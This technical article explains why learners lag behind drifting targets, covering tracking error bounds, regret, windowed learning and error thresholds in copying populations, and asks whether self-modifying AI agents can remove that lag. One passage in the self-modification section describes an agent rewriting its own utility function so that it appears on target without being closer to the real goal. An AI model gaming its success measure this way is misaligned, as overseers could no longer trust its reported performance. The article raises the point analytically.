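# Adaptive AI systems and fast-changing targets: why learners lag, and whether self-modification helps

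## Adaptive systems, moving targets and self-modification

An adaptive system changes its own state in response to feedback so as to do better by some measure. Examples include animals, immune systems, spam filters and neural networks in training. Each needs time and evidence to adjust, and conditions may change in the meantime. Biologists, control engineers and computer scientists have studied this problem, mostly for systems whose way of learning stays the same. Some newer systems can modify how they learn, which raises the question of whether they can keep up with conditions that change too fast for a fixed learner.

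The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which neuropsychologists give their patients, shows the problem on a small scale. A person sorts cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols. The examiner has a rule in mind, such as "sort by colour", but only says "right" or "wrong" after each card. After about ten correct cards in a row, the examiner switches to another rule without warning. People with certain frontal-lobe injuries tend to keep sorting by the old rule long after it has stopped working.

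Even a perfect sorter makes some errors, though. Suppose the sorter knows the three possible rules, and no two rules put a card in the same pile. It gets the first card after a switch wrong because it can't yet know that the rule has changed. Two rules remain, and it picks the wrong one half the time, so it makes an average of 1.5 errors per switch. With ten correct sorts between switches, it gets 13% of the cards wrong. With only two, it gets 43% wrong, although it learns just as well.

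Suppose the sorter can change its own method. If it starts counting cards and finds that the switch always follows ten correct sorts, it can drop the old rule in time, and its average falls to half an error per switch. If it also works out the order in which the examiner goes through the rules, it makes no errors. But if the switches come rarely, at random moments, and lead to a random rule, there is no pattern to learn and the average stays at 1.5. So redesign helps a great deal when the examiner follows a fixed pattern and not at all when the switches are random, but it is hard to say in general which kind of examiner a system is facing.

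### Targets that move

The target is the state or behaviour that would be best for the current objective in the current environment. Drift is the target's movement over time, and the drift rate is how far it moves per step. An environment or data source is non-stationary if its statistical rules change over time.

The target can move because the objective changes or because the environment does. If a delivery firm tells its route planner to save fuel instead of time, the best route can change even though the roads are the same. The best route can also change when a bridge closes and the objective stays the same. The distinction depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. In the card test, the cards never change, so the switch looks like a new objective. But if the sorter's objective is to hear "right" as often as possible, that objective has stayed the same and the examiner,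 who is part of the environment, has changed. The gap is the same size under either description, because the sorter is equally wrong.

When a target drifts, a learning system should track it, which means continually adjusting to stay near it. Convergence, which means approaching a fixed state that then needs no further change, is the wrong goal in this case. Konda and Tsitsiklis, who work on stochastic approximation (methods that approach an answer through noisy measurements), explain that when the statistics of the noise change, the point to which the algorithm would have converged also changes. They consider it sensible to aim to follow that point closely after an initial settling-in period.

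A learner that never settles on a fixed solution isn't necessarily defective, because tracking can improve performance even when the environment doesn't change. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, by Sutton, Koop and Silver, presents a small prediction problem with fixed rules on which a tracking learner outperforms every converging one. It also reports the same effect in a program that learns to play Go.

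### The law of adaptation

One proposed definition conflicts with this. In 2009 José Antonio Martín H., Javier de Lope and Darío Maravall put forward a "law of adaptation", according to which every adaptive system ends up in a state where nothing stimulates it any more. Their formal version starts from the idea of a stimulus. An event E is a stimulus for a system S if S is more likely to change when E happens than it is in general:

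P(S changes | E) > P(S changes)

The system is adaptive if, for every such event, the difference between these two probabilities goes to zero over time. For example, when you rest your hand on a table, you feel the surface at first but hardly notice it after a while. Adaptive systems therefore converge by definition.

The definition works only if E keeps recurring and requires the same response each time. If E doesn't recur, the system has no chance to get used to it. If the required response changes, getting used to E may be a mistake, because the old response no longer works. For example, when light varies constantly, the pupil of an eye should keep narrowing and widening. Under the definition, a pupil that does so never qualifies as adaptive, but one that reacts for a while and then seizes up does.

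One could read this more generously and say that the light reaching the retina settles down even though the pupil does not. The three authors themselves distinguish a static equilibrium from a dynamic one that takes energy to hold. This reading is close to an older, cybernetic definition. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Adaptation*, an entry in an online reference work on cybernetics, defines behaviour as adaptive if it keeps certain essential variables within physiological limits, and gives the pupil as one example. That definition does not require the behaviour itself to stop.

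Biologists and engineers have long used the word "adaptation" in more than one sense. *A Glossary for Systems Biology* defines it both as the return of a response to its starting level while the signal persists and as a system's compensation for changes in its environment. The law of adaptation fits the first sense. Moving targets involve the second, which is the sense used in the definition at the start of this section.

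### The simplest lag

In the simplest model of how far a tracking system falls behind, the target moves a distance v along a line at every step, and the estimate closes a fraction η of the observed gap. The fraction η, called the step size or learning rate, sets how strongly each new observation changes the estimate. The model leaves out noise for now.

Suppose the gap is g. The update removes ηg of it and leaves (1 − η)g. Then the target moves on and adds v. So

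new gap = (1 − η)g + v

The gap stops changing when g = (1 − η)g + v, and solving for g gives

g = v/η

If the target moves v = 0.1 per step and the estimate closes a fraction η = 0.2 of the gap per step, the gap settles at 0.5. An estimate that starts on target falls behind by 0.1, then 0.18, then 0.244, and the gap keeps growing towards 0.5. At 0.5, a fifth of the gap is 0.1, which is how far the target moves per step, so the gap stops growing. A gap of 0.5 also means the estimate is where the target was five steps earlier, a lag of 1/η steps.

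This distance is the lag, the part of the distance to the target that arises because the target has moved since the system gathered its evidence. The tracking error is the total distance, from lag and noise together. Without noise, the two are equal, and a larger η reduces them. Setting η to 1 cuts the gap to 0.1, a single step of drift. Real observations are noisy, and a large step size passes the noise on to the estimate, so some error remains even at the best setting.

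This crude model has the same form as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard account of animal conditioning from 1972: ΔV = αβ(λ − V). Here V is the strength of a learned association, λ is the strength that the outcome would support, and αβ corresponds to η. If λ drifts at a constant rate, V trails it by the drift rate divided by αβ.

Failing to converge is different from failing to keep up. The estimate in the example never converges, because it keeps moving by 0.1 at every step, but it does keep up, because the gap never exceeds 0.5. A learner built to converge by averaging everything it has seen works very well for a fixed target with noisy observations. When the target drifts, the average lies halfway back along its path, so after 100 observations the learner trails the latest one by 4.95, and the gap grows without limit. The learner's step size shrinks with every observation, reaching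 1/100 by the hundredth, and its estimate moves only 0.05 per step while the target moves 0.1.

The steady gap v/η is specific to one update rule. A rule that also added the known drift v to each update would have no steady gap in this noiseless setting. Some lag is therefore a flaw in the method that a better design would remove.

### What a system can change about itself

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines self-modification as an agent's ability to alter the components, at several levels, that govern its own learning and decision-making.

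| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Numbers that a fixed rule adjusts | The weights of a neural network in training |
| Learning rule | How feedback turns into an adjustment | The step size, or the choice of optimiser |
| Representation | What the system is able to express | A model of straight lines gains curves |
| Architecture | How information flows between the parts | The layers of a network, or the order of an agent's work stages |
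| Code and tools | The program that runs the learner and the operations open to it | An agent writes itself a new search tool |
| Selection procedure | How the system proposes, tests and accepts changes | A program rewrites the instructions by which it edits itself |

Self-modification here means a lasting change that a system makes to its own learning rule, representation, architecture, tools or code, including the code that selects further changes. Ordinary parameter changes do not count, because a system that adjusts its weights by an unchanging rule is the fixed learner against which self-modifying systems are compared.

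*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that write software and learn from doing so, divides the changes differently. It treats model parameters as the deepest thing such an agent can change, below its architecture and its "assets" (memory, skills, tools and context). This order makes sense because the survey is concerned with how many later decisions a change affects and how hard the change is to reverse. Most of the agents it covers leave the language model alone and rewrite parts of the harness, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and code around the model that make it an agent. A language-model agent is self-evolving if it rewrites its harness based on experience and keeps the changes for later tasks. Repairing a customer's program does not count, because it leaves the agent unchanged.

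To count as self-modification, a change must also come from the system itself, which depends on how the system is defined. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, points out that a model retrained by its engineers has not modified itself. If the system includes the training machinery as well as the model, the same retraining may count as self-modification. Koch advises stating the system's boundary and keeping to it, which the literature on self-improving AI does not always do.

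Koch's scheme has one more level, the criterion by which a system judges its own changes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) draws the same distinction, between agents that can change their policy (how they act) and agents that can change their utility function (what they are trying to achieve). An agent that can change its utility function can move its own target. The system whose estimate trails by 0.5 could close the gap at once by making its current position the target, but it would be no closer to the original target. Testing whether self-modification removes lag therefore requires a measure of success that the system cannot change.

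### The argument in four premises

The case that fast-changing targets set a limit, and that self-modification might lift it, has four premises:

1. Adaptation takes time and evidence.
2. Targets can move faster than that time and evidence allow a system to follow.
3. The resulting lag limits performance.
4. A system that could rewrite its own way of learning would remove the lag.

Sceptics accept the first three and deny the last.

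A learner clearly needs time and evidence to adapt when the target can move without notice, as the card sorter's first error after each switch shows. The claim about speed needs qualifying. In the linear model, the estimate can keep pace with a target moving at any speed, although a target ten times faster widens the gap from 0.5 to 5. The system loses the target altogether only if there is another problem, such as a cap on how far it can move in one step. Lag is not always harmful, either. By the cybernetic standard, a system that trails by 0.5 is well adapted if it can tolerate being off by 1.

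Most of the dispute concerns the last premise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes the hopeful view that self-modifying agents can improve continuously, without the fixed limits of static algorithms. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) supports this view by arguing that a fixed improvement procedure can improve a system only within the bounds of the procedure's design. Adding a second procedure to improve the first moves the bound up a level, and each further procedure has the same problem. The paper instead proposes combining the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes improvements into a single program that can edit both.

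That is a good argument against fixed improvement procedures but a weaker one about lag, because a limit on how good a system can become is different from a delay in noticing that the world has changed. The experiments in *Hyperagents* do not show that self-modification reduces lag. The programs improved at several kinds of task, but the tasks came from fixed distributions, the underlying language models stayed frozen, and in the main experiments so did the procedures for evaluating programs and choosing which to develop further. The researchers say they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

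On the sceptical side, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, observe that a system which switches between update rules is still a learner. It chooses those rules from limited evidence, so chance patterns can mislead it. They also prove that if nothing limits the capacity a system can reach by editing itself (the range of functions it can represent), edits that each look like an improvement can make a learnable task unlearnable. These results show that a system that rewrites itself still needs evidence. But the theorems assume data from a single unchanging distribution, so they leave open how such a system fares when the distribution changes and old evidence no longer applies.

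A self-modifying agent's changes can be out of date, depending on when it adopts them. Zhou and colleagues note that an agent that adopts a change early acts on fresh but incomplete evidence, while one that waits can test the change more widely but starts using it later. The card sorter faces the same choice. If it needs to see five switches to be confident that they follow every tenth correct sort, and the examiner changes the schedule after every five switches, the sorter will always be using the previous schedule.

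## The smallest error a learner can reach against a drifting target

Because its observations are noisy, a learner with a fixed update rule also has to trade off lag against noise. In the noiseless model the lag is v/η, so the largest step size is best. Now suppose that each observation of the target carries a random error with mean zero and variance σ². With η = 1, the estimate equals the latest observation and takes on all of its error. A small η averages over many observations, so their errors partly cancel, but the estimate lags more because the older observations show where the target used to be.

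For a target that moves steadily along a line, both costs have exact formulas. The estimate still trails by v/η on average. At each step it keeps a fraction 1 − η of its old random error and takes on a fraction η of a new one, so the variance s of its random error settles where s = (1 − η)²s + η²σ². Solving for s and adding the squared lag gives

mean squared error = (v/η)² + ησ²/(2 − η)

With v = 0.1, as before, and σ = 1, the two parts come to:

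| Step size η | Squared lag | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.00 | 0.03 | 4.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Under the stated conditions, the rule's long-run tracking error is smallest at a step size of about 0.31, where it totals 0.29. This minimum is the rule's error floor.

### A bound with three terms

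Most learners do not observe their target directly. A spam filter never sees the best possible filter, only emails that it sorted rightly or wrongly. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, give a bound for this more general case. At each time t, some function measures how badly each possible setting of the learner would do, and the target x_t* is the setting where that function is lowest. The learner gets a noisy estimate of the function's slope, or gradient, at its current setting x_t, and moves downhill by η times that slope. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, and variants of it train most neural networks. With a constant step size,

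E‖x_t − x_t*‖² ≲ (1 − μη)^t ‖x_0 − x_0*‖² + ησ²/μ + (Δ/μη)²

The left side is the expected squared distance between learner and target, and the sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The other symbols are:

- μ is the least curvature of the function. At a distance r from the lowest point the slope is at least μr, so a larger μ means a stronger pull towards the target.
- L is the greatest curvature, which keeps the slope to at most Lr. The bound holds for step sizes up to 1/(2L), since much longer steps could overshoot.
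- σ² is a ceiling on the variance of the error in the estimated slope.
- Δ is a ceiling on how far the target moves per step. More exactly, Δ² is a ceiling on the expected squared distance.

The first term is the remaining starting error, which shrinks by a fraction μη at every step. With μη = 0.1, about half a percent of it remains after 50 steps. The noise term, ησ²/μ, grows with the step size. The drift term, (Δ/(μη))², is the square of the simple model's lag, v/η, with Δ in place of v and μη in place of η. The lag depends on μη here because a step of size η down a slope of μr closes a fraction μη of the gap.

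Once the starting error has gone, the best step size is the one that minimises the sum of the other two terms. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives σ²/μ = 2Δ²/(μ²η³), so

best η = (2Δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3)

and the floor is about 1.89 (Δσ²/μ²)^(2/3). At this step size the noise term is twice the drift term.

If μ = L = σ = 1 and the target moves Δ = 0.01 per step, the best step size is about 0.058. The noise term is then 0.058 and the drift term 0.029, so the floor on the squared distance to the target is about 0.088. This corresponds to a distance of about 0.3, or thirty times as far as the target moves in one step. Doubling Δ to 0.02 raises the floor to about 0.139 and the distance to 0.37, an increase in distance of only about a quarter. Halving the distance requires a target that moves one-eighth as fast.

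These numbers show how the floor grows but can't be used to predict its level, because the bound holds only up to a constant. The one-dimensional model with steady drift meets all the bound's conditions, but the exact formula gives a floor of 0.057 instead of 0.088, so the bound overstates it by about half. When the drift doubles, the exact floor rises to 0.091, and both floor and bound grow by a factor of about 1.6.

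The average error can also be low even when some runs go badly, which matters for a system that gets only one run. Cutler and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the result for noise and drift that rarely take extreme values. At any given time after the learner has settled, its squared distance from the target is within a factor of order log(1/δ) of the floor, with probability 1 − δ.

The best long-run step size is slow at the start. A learner that begins 10 units from the target and uses steps of 0.058 needs about 117 steps before its starting error falls to the floor. Cutler and colleagues show that the learner does better if it starts with a step size of 1/(2L) and repeatedly moves it halfway towards the best long-run value. In the example, this gives 0.5, 0.28, 0.17, 0.11 and so on. The steps level off at 0.058, so the learner doesn't lose the target the way one that averages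 everything would.

When the target moves fast enough, the formula for the best step size gives more than 1/(2L), the largest step that the proof covers. This happens when Δ/σ is at least √(μ/16L³), or in the example, when the target moves at least a quarter of the noise's standard deviation per step. In this high-drift regime the learner should take steps of 1/(2L), much as it would without any noise. Cutler and colleagues consider the regime uninteresting as an optimisation problem because there is no longer a trade-off between noise and drift to balance. The learner is also furthest behind in this regime. The two terms for the squared distance add up to 4.5 when Δ = 1 and 16.5 when Δ = 2, so doubling the target's speed nearly doubles the distance, as it does in the noiseless model.

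Gradient descent is often modified with momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one to smooth out noise. Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, derive the same three terms for plain gradient descent and find an extra penalty for momentum, which grows without limit as β approaches 1. Momentum carries forward slopes from earlier steps, and these point to where the target used to be. In their experiments, ranging from drifting quadratic functions to a small neural network, tracking got worse with more momentum and with more drift.

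Jin, Zheng and Guo (2026) report the opposite result in *Momentum LMS Theory beyond Stationarity*. They added momentum to least mean squares, an old signal-processing rule, and it adapted faster than the usual optimisers on synthetic and real data streams. The two results are compatible because Jin and colleagues keep β below a fixed multiple of the step size, while the heavy penalties occur when β is near 1 and the drift is of the worst kind. Momentum also acts partly as a larger step size. In the steady-drift model it cuts the lag from v/η to (1 − β)v/η, which helps a learner whose steps were too small.

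### A floor for every estimator

The results so far apply to particular methods, and another method might do better. Ruling that out requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no method of a stated kind can guarantee a worst-case error below a given level. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, proves upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant for one simple family of problems.

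The target in this family is the fixed point of a map, the one position that the map leaves unchanged. The learner applies the map to its current estimate, receives a noisy version of the output and moves a fraction η of the way towards it. Such problems arise in reinforcement learning, where a program improves its estimates of future reward by applying the same update repeatedly. Each application of the map closes at least a fraction κ of the distance to the fixed point, where κ is between 0 and 1.

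Khodadadian adds up the expected squared error over T rounds and measures the target's movement by W, the sum of the squared distances that it moves. Squaring makes jumps expensive. A target that travels a distance of 1 in a single jump has W = 1, but one that covers the same distance in 100 equal steps has W = 0.01. If the learner starts at a distance D from the target and the noise is independent from round to round, then

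total squared error ≤ D²/(ηκ) + ησ²T/(κ(2 − ηκ)) + W/(η²κ²)

The terms again stand for the starting error, the noise and the drift, but this bound has no hidden constant. A learner that starts on target and uses the best step size for a slightly simplified version of the bound keeps the total below 2(σ²T)^(2/3) W^(1/3) / κ^(4/3), provided this step size is at most 1.

The lower bound is for a target on a line and noise with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The learner may query the map q times per round. For any estimator whatever, some target sequence within the budget W makes the total squared error at least a constant times

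(σ²T/q)^(2/3) W^(1/3) / κ^(4/3)

The result requires at least 16 rounds and W between 16ν²/T² and ν²T/32, where ν² = σ²/(qκ²) is the variance of the best reading of the target from one round of queries. If W is below this range, the target hardly moves and the learner can treat it as fixed, and if W is above it, the target moves so far between rounds that old readings add little to the current one. The two bounds match in the part of this range where the best step size is at most 1.

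If the target moves a distance Δ every round, W is about TΔ², and dividing the total error by T gives an error per round of order (Δσ²/κ²)^(2/3). This is the floor of Cutler and colleagues with κ in place of μ. So for this family, no redesign of the learner can change how the worst-case error grows with drift and noise.

It might still change the level by a lot. The constant is 1/4096 in the lower bound and 2 in the upper bound. With σ = κ = q = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the guarantee is 0.093 per round, and the proven minimum is about 0.00001. The true minimum lies between the two, probably closer to the guarantee, because proofs of this kind use very loose constants to keep the algebra simple.

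Khodadadian's proof divides time into blocks of m rounds. In each block the target traces a triangle, either rising from zero and returning or dipping and returning. The triangles are so shallow that their direction is hard to distinguish from the noise, and any estimator gets at least a quarter of the directions wrong on average. Each wrong direction adds about the same error, a small fraction of ν², whatever the block length, because longer blocks have shallower triangles. The total error therefore depends on how many blocks fit into T rounds. Shorter blocks need steeper triangles, and the total movement can reach ν²T/(4m³). The budget W therefore allows blocks of length proportional to (ν²T/W)^(1/3), and multiplying ν² by the number of such blocks gives the bound.

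The result also holds for estimators that use every observation before estimating. Such an estimator has no lag, because it can use observations from just after each moment as well as just before, but it still can't determine which way the triangles point. Hindsight therefore reduces the error by at most a constant factor. The floor remains even without lag because the target doesn't stay near any one position long enough for the noise to average out.

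Correlated noise raises the floor. If a thermometer reads too high now, it may well still read too high a minute later, and averaging the two readings removes little of the error. Khodadadian describes this with a factor τ, which is 1 for independent errors. If the correlation between errors is multiplied by χ each round, then τ = (1 + χ)/(1 − χ), so χ = 0.5 gives τ = 3. Averaging then works as though the noise variance were τσ², which multiplies the floor by τ^(2/3), or about 2.1 for χ = 0.5. A second lower bound shows that, within a somewhat narrower range of W, no estimator can avoid this increase, even one given the pattern of the correlations. Part of the reason is that a slowly wandering error looks like a slowly wandering target. The increase stops once errors persist much longer than the period over which the learner averages, because the average is then no less accurate than a single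 reading.

### Learning from a window of recent examples

A learner can also retrain on its n most recent examples instead of adjusting an estimate step by step. Choosing n involves the same trade-off as choosing a step size. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) recounts the standard analysis for a learner that picks a classifier from a fixed family, such as all straight lines that divide a plane in two. The analysis depends on the family's capacity, measured by its VC dimension d, which is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, d is 3.

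The drift rate Δ has a different meaning here. It is the most by which the probability of any event can change from one step to the next. Leaving out constants, the learner's error, compared with the best classifier in the family, is about

√(d/n) + nΔ

The first part is chance error from having only n examples. The second arises because the oldest examples come from a distribution up to nΔ away from the current one. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives a best window of n = (d/4Δ²)^(1/3), which is of order d^(1/3) Δ^(−2/3), and the smallest error is about 1.89 (dΔ)^(1/3).

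With Δ = 0.0001 and d = 10, the best window holds about 630 examples and the floor is about 0.19. Raising d to 1,000 lengthens the window to about 2,900 examples and raises the floor to 0.88, which is no useful guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1, since tossing a coin gives an error of 0.5. A richer family needs more examples to choose among its members, so a learner that adds capacity to cope with change also has to use older evidence. A richer family may still be the better choice, because the error is measured against the best member of the family, and a richer family may contain a much better one.

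The learner can use the formula for n only if it knows Δ, which it rarely does. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm chooses a window without estimating the drift rate, which is often impossible with only one example from each distribution. It starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window, comparing the latest n examples with the latest 2n, until the two samples differ by more than the chance error expected for their size. Apart from a very slowly growing term, the resulting error is within a constant factor of what a learner with the best window could guarantee.

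### Drifting densities and drifting concepts

The cube root also appears outside classification. A second paper, *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023), considers a learner that sees one random draw per step and estimates the current probabilities of k possible outcomes. If the distribution moves by at most Δ per step, the smallest worst-case error is of order (kΔ)^(1/3), with matching upper and lower bounds. The learner reaches it with a window of order (k/Δ²)^(1/3) draws. The paper also proves that the same rate applies to the average error of a learner that must give an estimate at every step, so the learner can't limit its large errors to a few steps.

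The same lower bound on the error applies to classifiers. A family that contains a classifier for every subset of the k outcomes has VC dimension k. Estimating how often each of these classifiers outputs "yes" means estimating the probability of every subset, which is the density problem again.

A learner can do better when the labels are perfectly reliable. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) reviews and extends work on this case. The inputs always come from the same distribution, and an unknown rule, called the concept, determines their labels. At each step the concept may change its label on at most a fraction Δ of the inputs. A learner can keep its probability of a mistake below ε if Δ is at most of order ε²/d, so it can reach an error of order √(dΔ).

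The difference arises because a learner gains more from each example when the labels are error-free. A classifier that agrees with n error-free labels has an error of about d/n, ignoring a logarithm, compared with √(d/n) for noisy labels. Adding nΔ for drift and minimising the sum over n gives a window of √(d/Δ) and a minimum error of 2√(dΔ). For Δ = 0.0001 and d = 10, the window is about 316 examples and the error is 0.06, compared with 0.19 for noisy labels.

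Even when every label is correct, drift can keep a learner's error above some minimum. Hanneke and colleagues cite a construction by Helmbold and Long that divides the interval from 0 to 1 into d equal pieces. In each piece, the concept labels everything "yes" from the left end up to a boundary, which can move slightly at each step. Few examples fall near any one boundary, so the learner's information about where most of the boundaries are is usually out of date. For small ε, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε once the drift reaches about 55ε²/d. The same construction fits inside common families such as half-spaces and rectangles, so the tolerable drift for these is also at most of order ε²/d.

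The quality of the evidence thus determines how hard it is to reduce the error by slowing the target down:

| Drifting target | Evidence per step | Error floor, up to constants | Slowdown that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point on a line, fixed step size | Exact position | v/η | 2 times |
| Lowest point of a function (Cutler and colleagues) | Noisy slope | (Δσ²/μ²)^(1/3) | 8 times |
| Probabilities of k outcomes (Mazzetto and Upfal) | One random draw | (kΔ)^(1/3) | 8 times |
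| Best classifier in a family (Mazzetto and Upfal) | One example with a noisy label | (dΔ)^(1/3) | 8 times |
| Concept (Hanneke and colleagues) | One example with an exact label | √(dΔ) | 4 times |

The second row gives the distance to the target, not the squared distance. Each row defines Δ differently, so the table compares how the floors grow, not how high they are.

### Regret when the best choice keeps changing

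Researchers who study repeated decisions usually describe the same problem in terms of regret, a learner's total loss minus that of some benchmark. A common benchmark is the best single choice in hindsight, which is a poor one when the target moves. Suppose the target sits at 0 for half the rounds and at 1 for the other half, and the loss is the squared distance to the target. The best single choice is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 per round. A learner that always chooses 0.5 has no regret against this benchmark, although it is always 0.5 away from the target. Dynamic regret instead compares the learner with the best choice in each round, so the same learner's regret grows by 0.25 per round.

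Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, limit the target's movement with a variation budget V, which caps the total change in the cost functions over T rounds. Some learner can bring its worst-case regret per round down to zero if V grows more slowly than T, but no learner can if V grows in proportion to T. A target that keeps drifting at a constant rate makes V grow in proportion to T, so it leaves a permanent error. A target that gradually settles down does not.

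Besbes and colleagues also derive the slowest achievable growth of regret. When the functions have a minimum curvature and the learner sees noisy slopes, regret is of order log T if the functions never change and √(VT) if they do. Over 10,000 rounds with a budget V of 1, these are about 9 and 100, ignoring constants. If the learner sees only noisy costs, regret is of order √T for fixed functions and V^(1/3) T^(2/3) for changing ones, or 100 and about 464.

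*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* gives a simple argument for this last rate in a related setting, where the learner observes only the reward of the option it picks.

*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) divides the T rounds into blocks of H rounds and starts each block with a problem the learner has never seen. These restarts play the same role as Khodadadian's triangles. If the options have d features, the regret in each block is at least a constant times d√H, so the total regret is at least of order dT/√H. Shorter blocks increase the total regret but use more of the budget B. The shortest blocks that B allows are of order (dT/B)^(2/3) rounds, which makes the regret at least of order d^(2/3) B^(1/3) T^(2/3).

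A learner can do almost as well without knowing the budget V in advance. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) presents an algorithm that reaches the V^(1/3) T^(2/3) rate without that knowledge, up to logarithmic factors and an added √T term. As with Mazzetto and Upfal's window, the target's movement limits the learner more than not knowing how fast it moves.

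### What the bounds assume

A lower bound of this kind describes the worst case within a class of targets. For any learner, some target in the class keeps the error high, but the target the learner actually faces may be much easier to follow. Mazzetto and Upfal give an extreme example in which most of the probability, 1 − Δ, stays where it is and the remaining Δ moves to new outcomes at every step. The drift per step is as large as Δ allows, so a learner that knows only the drift per step can guarantee an error no better than (kΔ)^(1/3). But every past distribution is within Δ of the current one, and a learner that knows this can use a long record to bring its error down to order Δ. With k = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the two rates are 0.1 and 0.0001.

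Targets that wander at random are also easier to track. For worst-case drift, Jin and colleagues bound the drift's contribution to the distance at order Δ/η. If the target's movements average out to zero and are not too strongly correlated, the contribution falls to order Δ/√η, because steps in opposite directions cancel. With Δ = 0.01 and η = 0.05, that is 0.045 instead of 0.2. Cutler and colleagues extend their bound to targets that move in response to the learner, as long as the response is weak enough.

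The bounds also treat the supply of observations as fixed. Khodadadian's q shows how much a larger supply would help. Eight times as many independent readings per round would cut the squared error to a quarter and halve the distance, the same improvement as slowing the target eightfold. Sampling more often also helps, because the target moves less between readings. But readings taken close together often share the same error. If doubling the sampling rate also doubles τ, the noisier average cancels the benefit of the shorter interval, and the floor stays the same.

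## Rates of change at which the target is lost

In the tracking models discussed so far, the learner never loses the target completely, however fast the target moves, because its correction towards the target grows with the gap between them. Some systems, however, get a signal only when they are already close to the target.

If the simple tracker gets no signal from a target more than a distance r away, its largest possible correction is ηr per step, and it keeps up only while the target's speed v is below ηr. With η = 0.2 and r = 1, the limit is 0.2 per step. At v = 0.19, the gap settles at 0.95. At v = 0.21, it would settle at 1.05, but on the fourteenth step it passes 1 and the signal vanishes. From then on, the gap grows by 0.21 per step. Even if the target later stops, the tracker can't return to it, because it has no signal to indicate which way to move.

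Noise can make a tracker lose a target that is slower than this limit. At v = 0.19 the tracker has a margin of only 0.05, and a few bad readings can carry it past the edge. The closer the target's speed is to the limit, the sooner this tends to happen.

### Populations of copying sequences

A similar breakdown occurs in the quasispecies model, which the chemist Manfred Eigen introduced in 1971 to describe molecules that copy themselves. Each molecule is a string of n letters, each either 0 or 1 in the simplest version. A "fitness landscape" gives every string a replication rate. The model keeps the total population constant, so strings that replicate faster displace the others.

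In the standard example, one string, the master, replicates h times as fast as every other, so the landscape is a single peak of height h on a flat plain. Each letter is copied correctly with probability q, so all n letters are copied correctly with probability Q = q^n. The master makes hQ accurate copies of itself in the time an ordinary string takes to make one copy, accurate or not. If hQ is above 1, the master settles at a share (hQ − 1)/(h − 1) of the population, and it and its close mutants form the quasispecies. If hQ is below 1, copying errors destroy the master faster than selection restores it, and the population spreads out over all possible strings.

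The error threshold is the point where hQ = 1. For n = 50 and h = 5, it is an error rate of about 3.2% per letter. At 1% per letter, Q is 0.605 and the master makes up 51% of the population.

The sudden loss depends on the flat plain. Jain and Krug (2006), in *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes*, explain that an error threshold exists only if the pull towards the peak weakens with distance. On the flat plain, the first mutation removes the master sequence's whole advantage and further mutations don't change the replication rate, so selection does not draw distant mutants back towards the peak. If each further mutation reduces the replication rate by at least as large a factor as the one before, the population stays near the peak at any error rate.

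### A peak that moves

*Error Thresholds on Dynamic Fitness-Landscapes* (Nilsson and Snoad, 1999) models a fitness peak that moves every m generations. Each time, the peak jumps from the current master string to a randomly chosen string that differs from it in one letter. The old master becomes an ordinary string, and the new one starts with whatever copies of it already exist. The population keeps up if each new master starts with at least as large a share of the population as the one before. Otherwise the starting share shrinks with every move until almost nothing is left.

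While the current master is rare, its share grows by a factor of e^((hQ − 1)m) before the next move. Some of its copies contain exactly one wrong letter. The next master is one particular string of this kind, and it arises with probability (1 − q)q^(n−1) per copy. Adding up these mutants and their own offspring gives the ratio G of the next master's starting share to the current one's:

G = (e^((hQ − 1)m) − e^((Q − 1)m)) × h(1 − q)/((h − 1)q)

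The population holds the peak if G is above 1. The formula has a growth factor (the difference of the two exponentials) and a mutation factor (the fraction after it). For n = 50, h = 5 and m = 2, they come to:

| Error rate per letter | Growth factor | Mutation factor | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2,835 | 0.000125 | 0.35 |
| 0.2% | 1,149 | 0.0025 | 2.9 |
| 2% | 4.9 | 0.026 | 0.12 |

The population can follow the moving peak only at intermediate mutation rates. At 0.01%, the master multiplies nearly 3,000-fold between moves, but so few mutants land on the next peak that each master starts with about a third of the previous one's share. At 2%, there are plenty of mutants, but the master loses so many copies to errors that it hardly grows.

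Nilsson and Snoad put the two thresholds for this case at copying accuracies of 0.988 and 0.9997, or error rates of 1.2% and 0.03%. The 0.988 figure comes from an approximation to the formula and agrees with their numerical solution of the full equations. Solving the formula itself gives a stricter threshold of about 0.992, probably because the formula omits mutants that reach the next peak from strings other than the master. With either figure, the peak's movement cuts the highest tolerable error rate to well under half of the 3.2% that a fixed peak allows.

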